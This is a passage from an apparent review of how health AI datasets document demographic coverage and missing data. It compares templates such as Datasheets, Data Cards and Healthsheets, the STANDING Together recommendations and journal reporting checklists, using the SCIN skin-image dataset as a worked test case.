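The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems.

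This exception helps a company that tests its own product, but it does not oblige a hospital to ask patients about ethnicity. Because the company may not pass the data on, a curator could not rely on the exception to release a public dataset with ethnicity attached. Publishing totals is easier, since the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. These laws also do not prevent a paper from stating that ethnicity coverage is 0% because the hospitals did not collect that information.

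### Disputed categories

Another objection is that the categories are too poor to be worth counting. Alderman and colleagues note that countries define race and ethnicity differently, and that tribe or caste may matter more in some places. The categories also change over time, and some people do not fit just one. According to KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data*, most American Indian or Alaska Native people, and most Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander people, identify with more than one race or ethnicity. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) criticise research on algorithmic fairness for collapsing gender, race and sexuality into single categories with little thought about what the variable captures.

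The rule for counting people can change a result as much as a missing denominator. SCIN's form let people tick several boxes for race or ethnicity. Suppose 100 people fill in such a form: 60 tick only White, 15 tick White and Hispanic, and 25 tick only Black. The non-White share is 25% if everyone who ticked White counts as White, and 40% if only those who ticked White alone do. Coverage is 100% in both cases because everyone answered.

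Skin type has similar problems. Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in the 1970s to choose doses of ultraviolet light for white patients with psoriasis, and the types for brown and black skin came later. The Monk scale has more dark tones, but Ward and colleagues point out that its designer intended it as a set of colour cards to hold against the skin, which a rater cannot do with a photograph.

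Merging categories to protect privacy makes them even cruder. Lin, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling disaggregation of Asian American subgroups*, argue that broad groups hide disparities between the people in them, and that reported race data in the United States remain inadequate although federal rules now require finer categories. Curators should record the finest categories they can and merge them only for publication, because nobody can later split a group that a hospital recorded only as "Asian".

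Counts are more useful when published with an explanation of their categories. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) found that unclear racial categories lead to inconsistent datasets and to models that do badly on groups the categories obscure. It proposes CIRCSheets, forms on which developers document why they chose their categories and how they assigned people to them. For SCIN, such a description could be short: contributors chose from eight racial or ethnic groups, could select more than one, and could decline to answer. Even readers who disagree with those eight groups would then know exactly what the 32.6% is a percentage of.

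## Datasheets, nutrition labels, data cards and Healthsheets

Curators can publish counts and explain their categories in a *dataset document*, a structured description that accompanies a dataset. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares five templates for writing one.

| Template | Proposed by | Dates | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Researchers mostly at Microsoft | 2018 draft, published 2021 | Written answers in seven sections |
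| Dataset Nutrition Label | Data Nutrition Project, a non-profit initiative | Versions in 2018, 2020 and 2022 | First a set of modules, some filled in by a program; now 51 questions on a website |
| Accountability documentation | Google | 2020 draft, published 2021 | Three documents that follow the stages of software development |
| Healthsheet | Google | 2022 | 83 questions in 11 sections |
| Data Card | Google | 2022 | Blocks of questions that teams can rearrange |

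Heinke and colleagues broke the templates down into 138 distinct pieces of information and found that 76 appear in only one template. For example, only the accountability documentation covers the cost of collecting the data. A curator's choice of template therefore affects what readers learn about the dataset.

SCIN, the collection of contributors' own skin photographs, is a convenient test of whether a template makes curators report the denominator. Of its 5,033 contributors, 2,596 gave their sex, and 1,732 of those were women. A template passes if curators cannot answer all its questions truthfully without giving the figure of 2,596 or an equivalent, such as the 51.6% of contributors who gave their sex.

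### Datasheets for Datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues posted a first draft in March 2018 and revised it for about two years, with comments from lawyers and from product teams at two large technology companies. The datasheet's questions follow the life of a dataset, from the reason for creating it to its maintenance.

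Heinke and colleagues count 56 questions in *Datasheets for Datasets*. The published version has 57 numbered prompts, but seven of them are "Any other comments?", so only 50 are specific. A draft from January 2020 had 60 prompts.

Sixteen of the 57 prompts deal with composition, and three of those concern the denominator. The first is "How many instances are there in total (of each type, if appropriate)?" An instance is a record, although a curator can list people as another type of instance. The second is "Is any information missing from individual instances?" If so, the curator should explain why. The third applies only to data about people. If the dataset identifies subgroups, the curator should explain how they are identified and "provide a description of their respective distributions within the dataset".

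SCIN's curators could truthfully answer that the dataset has 10,408 images from 5,033 contributors, that some contributors skipped optional questions, and that 66.7% of those who gave their sex were female. The last answer describes its denominator but doesn't give its size, so readers could not tell whether 100 people gave their sex or 5,000. The datasheet therefore fails the test, although a careful curator would probably add the number.

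The question about missing information excludes "intentionally removed information" but may include redacted text. It is unclear which category SCIN's masked values belong to, so a curator could reasonably leave them out of the answer.

The 2020 draft includes a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs for testing face recognition. Gebru and colleagues did not create the collection, so they compiled the answers from published sources. The datasheet lists women as 22.5% of "subjects", but the accompanying text describes the figures as a distribution of images. The 22.5% could therefore mean about 1,290 of 5,749 people or about 2,980 of 13,233 images. Women's share of the people could be very different from their share of the images, because the 1,680 people with more than one photograph supplied 9,164 of the images (69%).

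The same sample shows how reporting counts helps readers resolve errors. One table gives the number of people as 5,649, while the text gives 5,749. The text also reports 1,680 people with more than one photograph and 4,069 with only one, which add up to 5,749. The average of 2.30 photographs per person is consistent with that total.

Datasheets can also improve data collection. Gebru and colleagues want curators to read the questions before collecting any data. A curator who thinks about missing ethnicity data at that stage can still add a "prefer not to answer" box to the form to distinguish people who declined to answer from people who overlooked the question.

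### The Dataset Nutrition Label

A datasheet can run to several pages of prose. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposed a label that developers could scan quickly before choosing a dataset, as shoppers compare food labels. The first version was for tabular data and had seven modules. People write some, such as the description of each column, and a program can generate others. Only the Metadata module, which gives basic facts such as the file's name, size and licence, is compulsory.

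They demonstrated the label on a sample of data about payments from drug and device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals, which the newsroom ProPublica had compiled from US government records. The sample has 500 rows and 18 columns. The Statistics module lists the number of rows for each column and the percentage of those rows with no value. The last column of this table can be calculated from the other two.

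| Column | Rows | Missing | Rows with a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment amount | 500 | 9.4% | 453 |
| Transaction number | 500 | 6.8% | 466 |
| Date of payment | 500 | 5.4% | 473 |
| Programme year | 500 | 1.0% | 495 |

The module reports the coverage of each attribute, calculated from the data, so it doesn't rely on the curator's memory or goodwill. For a SCIN table with one row per contributor, it would list 5,033 rows, with sex missing in 48.4% of them. The module passes the test, but a curator can leave it out.

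The compulsory Metadata module gives missing data only as the percentage of empty cells in the whole table, which is 5.2% for the payments. An 18-column table would have the same percentage if 17 columns were complete and ethnicity was missing from 94% of the rows. A developer who saw only this module could not tell that most of the ethnicity data was missing.

The number of rows can also differ from the number of people. ProPublica gave a payment a separate row for each drug or device it related to, up to five. The Statistics module lists 230 distinct entries in the doctor identifier column, including the missing value, so the 500 rows cover at most 229 doctors. In a medical dataset with several rows per patient, the module would report the share of rows with a recorded ethnicity, which a reader might mistake for the share of patients.

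Heinke and colleagues report that the label changed in its second and third versions to present key facts in interactive panes with icons. Curators now fill it in on the Data Nutrition Project's website, and many of its questions come directly from the datasheet. If these include the questions on subgroups and missing information, the label has the same gap as the datasheet. The people who write the label must also describe how familiar they are with the dataset, which none of the other four templates requires. This description would help a reader judge an answer such as "no information is missing".

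### Data Cards

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) spent two years at Google developing the template in *Data Cards*, working with 12 teams on 22 cards for images, text, audio and other data. A card has rows of blocks, each with a title, a question and a space for the answer, and the blocks become more detailed from left to right. The paper lists 31 themes that a card can cover, while Heinke and colleagues count 15 in the template they examined.

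The questions come at three levels of detail, called *telescope*, *periscope* and *microscope*. For sensitive personal attributes, the telescope question is "Does this dataset contain Sensitive Human Attributes?", with boxes to tick for race, gender, age and so on. At the periscope level, the curator specifies whether the project collected each attribute on purpose or someone could infer it from the data. At the microscope level, the curator explains why the dataset includes the attributes and how they might affect its use.

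SCIN's curators could truthfully tick the boxes for age and race, say they collected both on purpose, and explain that they wanted to measure how varied the contributors were, all without giving a number. The wider framework behind the cards lists the number of instances, the breakdown of subgroups, and missing or duplicate data as separate topics, so a curator can cover all three without linking the missing values to a particular subgroup percentage.

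Data Cards come closer than datasheets to reporting coverage. Heinke and colleagues found that only the Data Cards template includes detailed statistics for each data field. Readers can see a field's coverage if the curator reports how many values it has.

Pushkarna and colleagues also describe a team that disclosed its missing values. The team had people label 100,000 *bounding boxes*, rectangles drawn around a person, with the person's apparent gender and age range. The boxes came from 30,000 photographs in Open Images, an existing collection. The team's data card listed nearly 40% of the age labels as "unknown". Google's internal reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable, so they asked how the labellers had decided when to choose "unknown". High rates turned out to be fairly typical for this kind of data. The team attributed theirs to the size of the boxes, 30% of which took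 up less than 1% of the image, and added a section on box sizes to the card.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Even if every one of those tiny boxes had an unknown age, they would account for only 30 of the nearly 40 percentage points, so almost a quarter of the unknown labels must be on larger boxes. Reviewers could ask about the gap, and readers can do this calculation, only because the card gave the percentage of unknowns.

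### Healthsheets

Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022), in *Healthsheet*, adapted the datasheet for health data after interviewing 21 experts, seven of whom had clinical expertise. They then tried it on three public datasets. One interviewee listed "How much missingness in data exists" among the things that were hard to find out when choosing a dataset.

The Healthsheet keeps nearly everything in the datasheet. By Heinke and colleagues' count, 46 of the datasheet's 47 pieces of information are also in the Healthsheet, which adds 21 more. Several of the additions matter for composition:

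- The curator gives the number of patients separately from the number of instances. None of the other four templates does this.
- For age, sex, ethnicity and similar attributes, the curator explains who assigned the categories and how, for example by self-report or from a hospital record.
- The curator lists the criteria for joining the study and the languages that staff used with patients.
- If people labelled the data, the curator gives the number of labellers, how many labelled each instance and how often they agreed.

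On subgroups, Rostamzadeh and colleagues kept the datasheet's wording almost unchanged, so a curator need only describe the "respective distributions" of the groups. With SCIN, the reader would learn that there were 5,033 contributors and that 66.7% of those who gave their sex were female, but, as before, not how many gave it. The Healthsheet does ask about coverage in its section on labels: "Which proportion of the data has gold standard labels?" A *gold standard* label is one confirmed by the most reliable method, such as a biopsy for cancer. Asking the same question about age, sex and ethnicity would have prompted curators to report how much of the data includes them.

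The structure of the demographic section makes the omission easier. It begins by asking whether the dataset identifies any demographic groups. Curators who answer no must consider whether a regulation prevented them from collecting the information, so a French hospital could explain why its data has no ethnicity. Curators who answer yes get different questions, none about missing values. SCIN's curators would answer yes, although nearly half of its contributors have no recorded ethnicity. Such partial coverage is common in health data, and a yes-or-no question cannot record it.

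Rostamzadeh and colleagues' own example has the same problem. They filled in a Healthsheet for MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from the same Boston hospital as the MIMIC-CXR X-rays. It gives the total as 46,520 patients and then lists these shares:

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Female | 44.1% |
| Male | 55.9% |
| White | 70.89% |
| Black | 9.4% |
| Hispanic | 3.27% |
| Asian | 2.3% |
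| Other | 14.04% |

The percentages come without counts, and there is no "unknown" group. If the figures describe patients, "Other" is about 6,530 people, who could be members of smaller ethnic groups, people with no recorded ethnicity, or a mix of both. If none of them had a recorded ethnicity, Black patients would be 10.9% of those with a known ethnicity, and their true share of all patients could be anywhere between 9.4% and 23.4%. If all of them belonged to other ethnic groups, Black patients' share would be 9.4%.

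The answer about missing information does not help. It covers laboratory results that are absent for some patients and identifying details that the hospital removed for privacy. The question explicitly excludes intentionally removed information, so even the form's designers did not apply that exclusion.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues did not create MIMIC-III, so they answered from websites, code repositories and papers, and for many questions wrote that they could not find the information. MIMIC-III was the only one of their three datasets whose creators had published such statistics. Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose that dataset owners confirm every answer, and an owner could count the unknown values in minutes.

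Heinke and colleagues' own diabetes dataset, AI-READI, also uses a Healthsheet. Of the five templates, the Healthsheet covers the most of what the STANDING Together recommendations request, though with large gaps. Very few other health datasets have one.

### Written answers and computed counts

The first nutrition label passed the test because a program had filled it in. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets, arguing that writing the answers makes curators think about what they are doing and gives them a chance to change it.

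There is some evidence that writing these documents helps people find problems in their data. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite Bandy and Vincent, who wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models, and discovered several thousand duplicates and a heavy skew towards certain genres. Pushkarna and colleagues describe a Google team that spent about 20 hours writing a card for a set of biographies meant to test translation. Writing it led the team to rethink some design decisions, and discussions with other staff helped them agree on what "gender" meant in the data. These are individual cases, and nobody compared them with teams that wrote no document.

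Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams often copied a finished data card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, which carried over answers that were false for the new dataset. Teams also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure, so a reader cannot tell whether the question does not apply or nobody checked.

The MIMIC-III Healthsheet has a subtler mistake. Its answer to a question about which patients the curators had excluded gives the criteria from a study of people coming off ventilators that used MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database. The answer looks specific and has a reference, so a reader would have little reason to doubt it.

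A program avoids errors of this kind because it counts the data directly, and it can repeat the count for each new version. It has other weaknesses, as the nutrition label for the payments data shows. One column is for the official number of the teaching hospital that received a payment. The label reports that 3.8% of the values are missing, so coverage appears to be 96.2%. However, the most common value is zero, and the 481 zeros and 19 missing values account for all 500 rows. The column contains no real hospital numbers. Zero presumably means that the payment went to a doctor.

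The same thing can happen with patients. If a hospital leaves the ethnicity field empty when staff don't ask, a program will count the missing values correctly. But if staff have to choose something and pick "unknown" or "other", a simple program will report that ethnicity is 100% complete.

A program also needs a specified unit to count, such as images or patients. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images from 400 patients. Sex is recorded for 300 patients with three images each, but not for the other 100, who have one each. Coverage is then 90% of images (900 of 1,000) and 75% of patients (300 of 400). Both figures are correct, and a program that counts rows will report 90% if each row is an image.

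The Statistics module can also compromise privacy, because it prints the least common value in each column with its count. For one drug in the payments data, the count is 1. That is harmless for public records of payments, but the same output for a table of patients with a rare diagnosis would break the rules on small counts described earlier. Holland and colleagues warn that some modules reveal enough about a dataset for an outsider to reconstruct part of it.

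These problems all have practical solutions, provided that the curator first supplies a few facts that the program cannot work out. The curator has to identify the column that distinguishes one contributor from another, list the codes that mean "unknown", and decide what to do when a contributor has two conflicting values. The program can then take four steps:

1. Count the distinct contributors, which gives the total.
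2. For each attribute, count the contributors who have a value other than one of the codes for "unknown".
3. Count the contributors in each group.
4. Merge or hide any count below the data holder's minimum, along with any other count that would reveal it.

Every percentage in the document would then come with its denominator. The procedure needs contributor identifiers, so it would not work for VinDr-CXR or Fitzpatrick17k. It also depends on what the identifiers represent. In SCIN, each contribution counts as one person, so a program could not detect somebody who had contributed twice.

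Encouraging reflection is a good reason to keep people writing the explanations, but a much weaker reason to have them enter the counts by hand, since typing a number into a form doesn't prompt reflection. A curator who sees that only 51.6% of contributors gave their sex has a reason to ask why, just as the reviewers did when they saw that 40% of the age labels were unknown. Curators may glance at a finished table and add nothing, so the form should still have a space beside each figure for the reason.

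Pushkarna and colleagues similarly divided the work between people and software. They found that a program often answers periscope questions, such as those about dataset size and statistical summaries, more accurately than a person does. Readers, however, strongly objected to automating fields that contain assumptions or reasons. DAIMS, a 2025 extension of the datasheet to medical data, also combines manual and automated work. It adds a checklist of 24 requirements for preparing the data, and its software checks some of them automatically.

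### Metadata that a program can read

A PDF with good counts helps someone reading about one dataset, but a developer who wants to search hundreds of datasets, or count a small group across 20 hospitals, needs the counts in a form that a program can read. Information about a dataset, such as these counts, is called *metadata*.

Most tables of data come as CSV files, which are plain text with a comma between values. Holland and colleagues point out that a CSV file does not describe how to interpret its contents, so a reader cannot tell why a cell is empty. In 2015 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, recommended a vocabulary for describing tables, but Holland and colleagues reported in 2018 that data scientists had not widely adopted it.

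They therefore stored the nutrition label in JSON, a text format in which every value has a name, so that a program can look up "missing" for any column. They imagined a central archive where a developer could search for face recognition datasets with a particular licence and more than 100,000 samples. If the labels also included how many contributors supplied each attribute, a dermatology team could search for collections in which at least 1,000 people gave their skin type.

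The tick boxes on a Data Card can also serve as search tags, one of the purposes Pushkarna and colleagues intended. But tags are too coarse for this search because they don't show how many people answered. A dataset in which two of 1,000 people stated their race would have the same "race" tag as SCIN, which has 2,614 answers.

In 2024 the industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a format for describing datasets. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, tables and columns in enough detail for a program to load them without custom code. The original version of Croissant has no standard property for the number of people who have a value in a column. A companion vocabulary for responsible AI includes a property for missing data, but the curator fills it in with free text, so it has the same weakness as the question in a datasheet.

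Croissant can still store coverage, because a curator may add a small table of counts to the description as an extra set of records. The obstacle is agreement. If one curator calls the column "n_known" and another calls it "respondents", a search program will not recognise them as the same thing. A shared set of names could be short. For sex in SCIN, the entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
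|---|---|
| Attribute | Sex at birth |
| How obtained | Self-report, optional question |
| Unit counted | Contribution, treated as one person |
| Total | 5,033 |
| With a value | 2,596 |
| Female | 1,732 |
| Not answered | Not published |
| Masked for privacy | Not published |

A program can calculate coverage, the share among known values, and the share of the total from these counts, so the curator doesn't have to choose which percentage to print. The curators have to supply the last two rows, because the released records also use "unknown" for masked values, and no program could tell which values were masked.

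## What the STANDING Together recommendations and journal checklists ask for

The STANDING Together recommendations came out of a much wider consultation than the five templates, each of which came from a single team. The consultation ran from December 2021 to November 2023. Alderman and colleagues reviewed existing standards, surveyed people who work with health data, and drew up 30 draft recommendations. They then used the *Delphi method*, in which a panel votes and comments on a questionnaire, the organisers revise it, and the panel votes again.

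The first online round had 194 participants from 25 countries, and 106 people completed the second. A third round, with 71 people, considered a single recommendation from a public consultation. In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham, removed three recommendations and added one. This left 29 of the 32 candidates (30, plus one from the consultation and one from the meeting).

Despite their size, the online rounds removed no recommendations, because none had the required 75% of voters in favour of excluding it. The 26 people at the meeting made all the removals, dropping any recommendation that received less than 70% of the votes. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired survey respondents may accept most items without much thought, and that strong voices can dominate a meeting. They also report that the project reached 58 countries, but that figure includes people who accessed the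 drafts on its website.

The percentages describing the STANDING Together voters may count some people more than once. The main text reports that 30.5% of participants were computer or data scientists, 20.5% were health professionals and 15.6% were members of the public, averaged across the three rounds. These percentages match 113, 76 and 58 out of 371, the total number of surveys completed (194 + 106 + 71). If the team calculated them this way, someone who voted in all three rounds was counted three times, and the percentages are shares of completed surveys rather than of people.

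Eighteen of the recommendations are for dataset curators and 11 are for *data users*, the people who train or test models on a dataset. They are split this way because bias depends on how a dataset is used, and a curator often cannot know what a collection of X-rays will be used for. The curator therefore describes the dataset, and the user judges whether it suits the purpose. The recommendations appeared without explanations in October 2023 as STANDING Together's *Recommendations for diversity, inclusivity, and generalisability in artificial intelligence health technologies*. The December 2024 paper added an explanation of each one, and some of the most useful requests are only in those explanations.

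### Groups, unknown values and missing data

Four of the 18 recommendations for curators bear directly on composition. The last column of this table shows how SCIN's curators could truthfully respond.

| Item | What curators should report | Possible response for SCIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2a | The groups present, how and why the curator chose the categories, and any groups known to be absent | Adults in the United States; children are absent because the study excluded them |
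| 1.2b | How the dataset provides attributes, any changes to them, and the proportion "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" | Sex is unknown for 48.4% of contributors |
| 1.2c | Attributes linked to unequal health outcomes, or reasons for their absence, and groups at risk of such outcomes | Race and ethnicity are included, with rare combinations masked |
| 1.3c | The proportion, nature and causes of missing data, differences between groups, and any imputation | The questions were optional, and the curators masked some answers |

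Item 1.2a covers which groups are in the dataset. A missing group, unlike a missing value, leaves no blank cell in the data. For example, people who find it hard to travel may never reach the appointment that would have admitted them to a clinical trial. However, item 1.2a asks only for a "summary" of the groups, so a curator could meet it with percentages alone.

Item 1.2b comes closest to asking for coverage, and it passes the SCIN test if SCIN's curators apply it to each attribute separately. They would then have to report that sex was unknown for 48.4% of contributors, which gives the coverage for sex. The datasheet and the Healthsheet would not require this.

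The wording does not quite require that, because "the proportion of attributes recorded as 'unknown' or 'other'" could mean one figure for each attribute or one for all of them together. A pooled figure would not show which attributes were often recorded that way.

The item also groups three answers that mean different things. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 contributors have no recorded ethnicity, 50 chose "prefer not to say", and 150 chose "other" because the form did not list their group. A curator who adds these up reports 30%, which suggests that coverage is 70%, but 850 people stated an ethnicity, so coverage is 85%. The curator needs to report the three figures separately and explain what "other" means. The MIMIC-III Healthsheet did not explain it.

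Readers also need the total behind a percentage, but the 2023 text never asks for it. The explanation of item 1.1a, published a year later, asks the curator to include the number of individuals and to say how readers can tell them apart if some have several records, which matters for splitting data by patient. However, the definitions allow a "data instance" to be a patient or an episode of care, so a curator could calculate the proportion of unknowns from hospital visits, and readers might assume it describes people.

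Item 1.2c covers *relevant attributes*, the recommendations' term for characteristics that may be associated with health outcomes. The programme was originally funded to work on racial and ethnic inequality, but the team widened the scope and decided against a fixed list, which would fit some countries badly. The item's explanation gives 18 examples, from age and disability to caste and tribe, and leaves the choice to the curator. As a result, two hospitals with similar patients can report different attributes, which makes their counts harder to pool. Curators can reduce this problem by giving a reason for each attribute they leave out, as the item requests.

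Item 1.3c calls for the "proportion, nature, and causes" of missing data throughout the dataset, including test results and diagnoses, and for any differences between groups. For a blood test, a curator can compare the share of missing results in men and women. Nobody can calculate from the dataset alone how often ethnicity is missing for Black patients, so comparisons of missing ethnicity have to use other attributes. For example, Andrews and colleagues found that English patients with dementia were more likely than average to have an ethnicity code.

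Alderman and colleagues define missing data as information that is absent "where it would be expected to be present", which leaves a gap. If a hospital never asks about ethnicity, a curator could argue that nobody expected the values and leave them out of the proportion of missing data. Item 1.2c would still call for a reason for their absence if ethnicity is a relevant attribute. But if four of five hospitals do not ask, the coverage figure depends on whether the curator counts their patients, and readers need to know which choice the curator made.

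The recommendations for data users address some of these gaps. Item 2.2d asks users to report a model's performance for each group that may be at risk of harm, and its explanation asks for confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty. If a "complete absence of data" makes this impossible for a group, users should explain. Partial coverage is more common, and item 2.3a addresses it indirectly by asking users to check whether a dataset's limitations differ for people whose attributes are "unknown", "prefer not to say" or "other". Cao's kidney study, for instance, had enough test patients of unknown race for such a check.

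Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt reflection, and prefer a written statement on each item to a yes or no. They argue that every dataset has limitations and that disclosing them makes it more useful. This is a good argument against scoring datasets by the number of items they meet, but it does not explain why the requests for figures are so loosely worded. A curator can report how many people have a recorded sex and still reflect on why it is missing for the rest.

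### How the five templates compare

The recommendations do not come with a form, and Alderman and colleagues suggest that curators structure their documentation with a datasheet or a Healthsheet, the sources of many of the recommended items. To test how well that would work, Heinke and colleagues divided the 18 recommendations for curators into 51 pieces of information and looked for each one in the five templates.

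The Healthsheet covers 29 of the 51 items that STANDING Together asks for (57%), more than any other template, and the Data Card covers the fewest, 16 (31%). Thirteen items (25%) appear in none of the five templates. These items include the competing interests of the dataset's creators, attempts to reduce bias, and bias that the labelling may have introduced.

These totals are a poor guide to which template reports denominators best. The Data Card scores lowest, yet its per-field statistics come closest to reporting coverage. Heinke and colleagues also matched questions that cover the same information at a high level, so a question about whether anything is missing could count as a match for one about what proportion is missing.

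The matching also involved judgement, so another team might get somewhat different totals. A different annotator broke down each document, and the group then settled disagreements together. Data Cards are especially hard to score because teams can add any block they like. Heinke and colleagues scored the standard template, but a real card could contain much more.

They also asked 29 people who create or use health datasets what the templates lacked. Participants who assessed the Healthsheet wanted patterns in missing data reported more thoroughly. Those who assessed the nutrition label wanted the reasons for missing data and more detailed demographic breakdowns. Those who assessed the Data Card wanted both the missing data and the reasons for it reported. Only 7 to 11 people rated each template's usefulness, but their answers suggest the same gap as the SCIN test.

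### Checklists for authors of studies

Many readers first learn of a dataset from a journal article about a model, which may have been written using a *reporting guideline*. According to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, most guidelines consist of full guidance and a checklist. They recommend what to include but don't dictate the order. Each guideline covers one kind of study.

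| Guideline | Kind of study | Numbers of people | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT | Randomised trials | Participants in each analysis, for each trial group | Losses and exclusions after randomisation, with reasons |
| STROBE | Observational studies | Participants at each stage of the study | Number of participants with missing data for each variable of interest |
| STARD | Accuracy of diagnostic tests | Flow of participants through the study | How authors handled missing results from the test or the reference standard |
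| TRIPOD+AI | Prediction models | Participants and outcome events in each analysis | Amount, overall and for each data source |
| CLAIM | AI in medical imaging | Patients or examinations included and excluded | How authors handled them |

The clearest request for coverage is in STROBE, a 2007 guideline for observational studies that was not written for AI. An observational study of SCIN's contributors would have to report that sex was missing for 2,437 people, and subtracting that from the total gives the denominator, 2,596. The requirement applies to each variable of interest, so a single figure for the whole dataset would not satisfy it. Its weakness is that authors choose which variables are of interest, and a team training a model on images may not include ethnicity.

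CONSORT has strict rules on denominators for results, because leaving out dropouts without saying so can make a trial look more successful. It also requires a table of participants' characteristics at the start of the trial, but its item on losses and exclusions covers people who leave the study or an analysis. A trial in which everyone finishes can therefore report no losses even if it lacks ethnicity data for half its participants. CONSORT-AI, an extension for trials of AI systems, adds an item on how investigators handled poor-quality or unavailable input data.

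TRIPOD+AI gives more detail on composition. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 main items, several of them with parts, for a total of 52. The guideline covers models that use traditional statistics or machine learning to estimate whether a patient has a condition or will develop one. Under item 20b, authors should report participants' characteristics overall and for each data source, including demographics, sample size, number of outcome events and "amount of missing data", and could use a table to do so.

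Item 20b does not require authors to report missing data separately for each attribute. If they did, a study of five hospitals would show, for example, that only one recorded ethnicity. But they could instead put "12% of values missing" at the bottom of each hospital's column and claim to have reported the amount. The item also lists demographics as an example of *predictors*, the characteristics a model uses to make its prediction. A model that reads only X-rays does not use sex as a predictor, so its authors might leave sex out of the table.

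Other TRIPOD+AI items ask for counts that the earlier calculations needed. Item 20c asks how the distribution of important characteristics compares between a model's development and evaluation data. This is useful for datasets like MIMIC-CXR, where Fan and colleagues' figures show that the test patients were much older. Item 21 asks for the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis, and item 23a asks for performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals. Read together, items 21 and 23a call for the number of women in the test data who had the disease.

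The guideline also covers the people who label the data. If deciding the outcome or measuring a predictor requires subjective judgement, items 8b and 9c call for the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. These details could have helped explain why raters in India and the United States rated SCIN's photographs differently, although the items do not cover how many cases each person rated.

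A study can comply with TRIPOD+AI and still have very poor data. Collins and colleagues point out that the checklist is for reporting and is not a tool for judging quality. Authors who do not know something on the list should say so. A paper that reports ethnicity for 3% of patients and says the hospitals did not collect it for the rest has followed the guideline.

CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, is less demanding. It first appeared in 2020 with 42 items. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) presents a revision with 44, which a panel of 72 people voted on in two rounds. Item 35 is "Numbers of patients or examinations included and excluded". Reporting either number would satisfy the item, even for a dataset like MIMIC-CXR, which has about three and a half times as many examinations as patients.

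Item 36 asks for the demographic and clinical characteristics of "cases" in each partition (training, tuning and test data). Item 12 asks how authors handled missing data and what biases imputed values may introduce. Authors could answer item 12 by writing that they excluded patients with missing values, without saying how many, although item 35 should supply that number. If they kept everyone and calculated the percentage of women from the known values, neither item 12 nor item 36 explicitly asks them to report how many values were known.

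CLAIM covers the units of data better. Item 20 asks for the level at which the partitions are separate, and the explanation of item 2 asks authors to put this in the abstract. A reader of a brain scan study could then tell from the abstract whether slices from the same patient could be in both the training and test data. Item 16 asks for the number of people who labelled the data and their qualifications, and item 18 asks how much their labels varied.

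STARD's items on missing data cover results of the test and of the *reference standard*, the method that establishes who has the disease, but not the patient's age or ethnicity. STARD also asks for a table of test results against the reference standard. A separate table for each subgroup would supply the counts that readers need to pool small studies. A 2021 protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, proposed a version for AI because much of the evidence on diagnostic algorithms had appeared without AI-specific guidance. The EQUATOR Network lists *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* as published on 15 September 2025.

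Some requirements apply to every kind of study. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, asks authors to give the absolute numbers behind figures such as percentages. This rule, like Lang and Altman's similar one, is valuable but not enough. SCIN's journal abstract complies with it but omits the total needed to calculate coverage.

### Whether checklists improve reporting

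McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, write that reporting guidelines can make reports more complete, especially when researchers know the guidelines well. The evidence for CLAIM is more mixed. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined the results of earlier reviews that had checked imaging studies against the 2020 version of the checklist, and obtained complete checklists for 421 studies published between 1997 and 2024.

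The typical study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. Eleven items were missing from at least half of the studies, and three of these concern composition: how authors handled missing data, the flow of participants through the study, and demographic and clinical characteristics in each partition. Because the review counted partly reported items as reported, even fewer studies must have given full information.

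Compliance was higher in studies published after CLAIM appeared than in earlier ones (P = 0.004), but the comparison had no control group, so other changes in the field could explain the difference. Compliance is the number of items reported divided by the number that the reviewers considered applicable. The number of items reported did not differ significantly between the two periods (P = 0.153), so part of the rise may come from reviewers deciding that fewer items applied to the later papers.

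Among studies published after 2020, compliance did not rise with the year of publication. Reporting of participant flow did improve in that period, but reporting of demographic characteristics showed no comparable trend. Studies in the most highly cited journals had better compliance, though it is unclear from the review whether those journals enforce the checklist or attract authors who report carefully anyway.

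The scores are somewhat uncertain. Of the 33 reviews in one part of the analysis, 28 used several readers, but only three measured how consistent the readings were. A common criticism in the reviews was that readers interpret the items differently. For composition, CLAIM's wording is too short to make clear whether a table of ages and sexes without ethnicity counts as "demographic characteristics", so each reader must decide.

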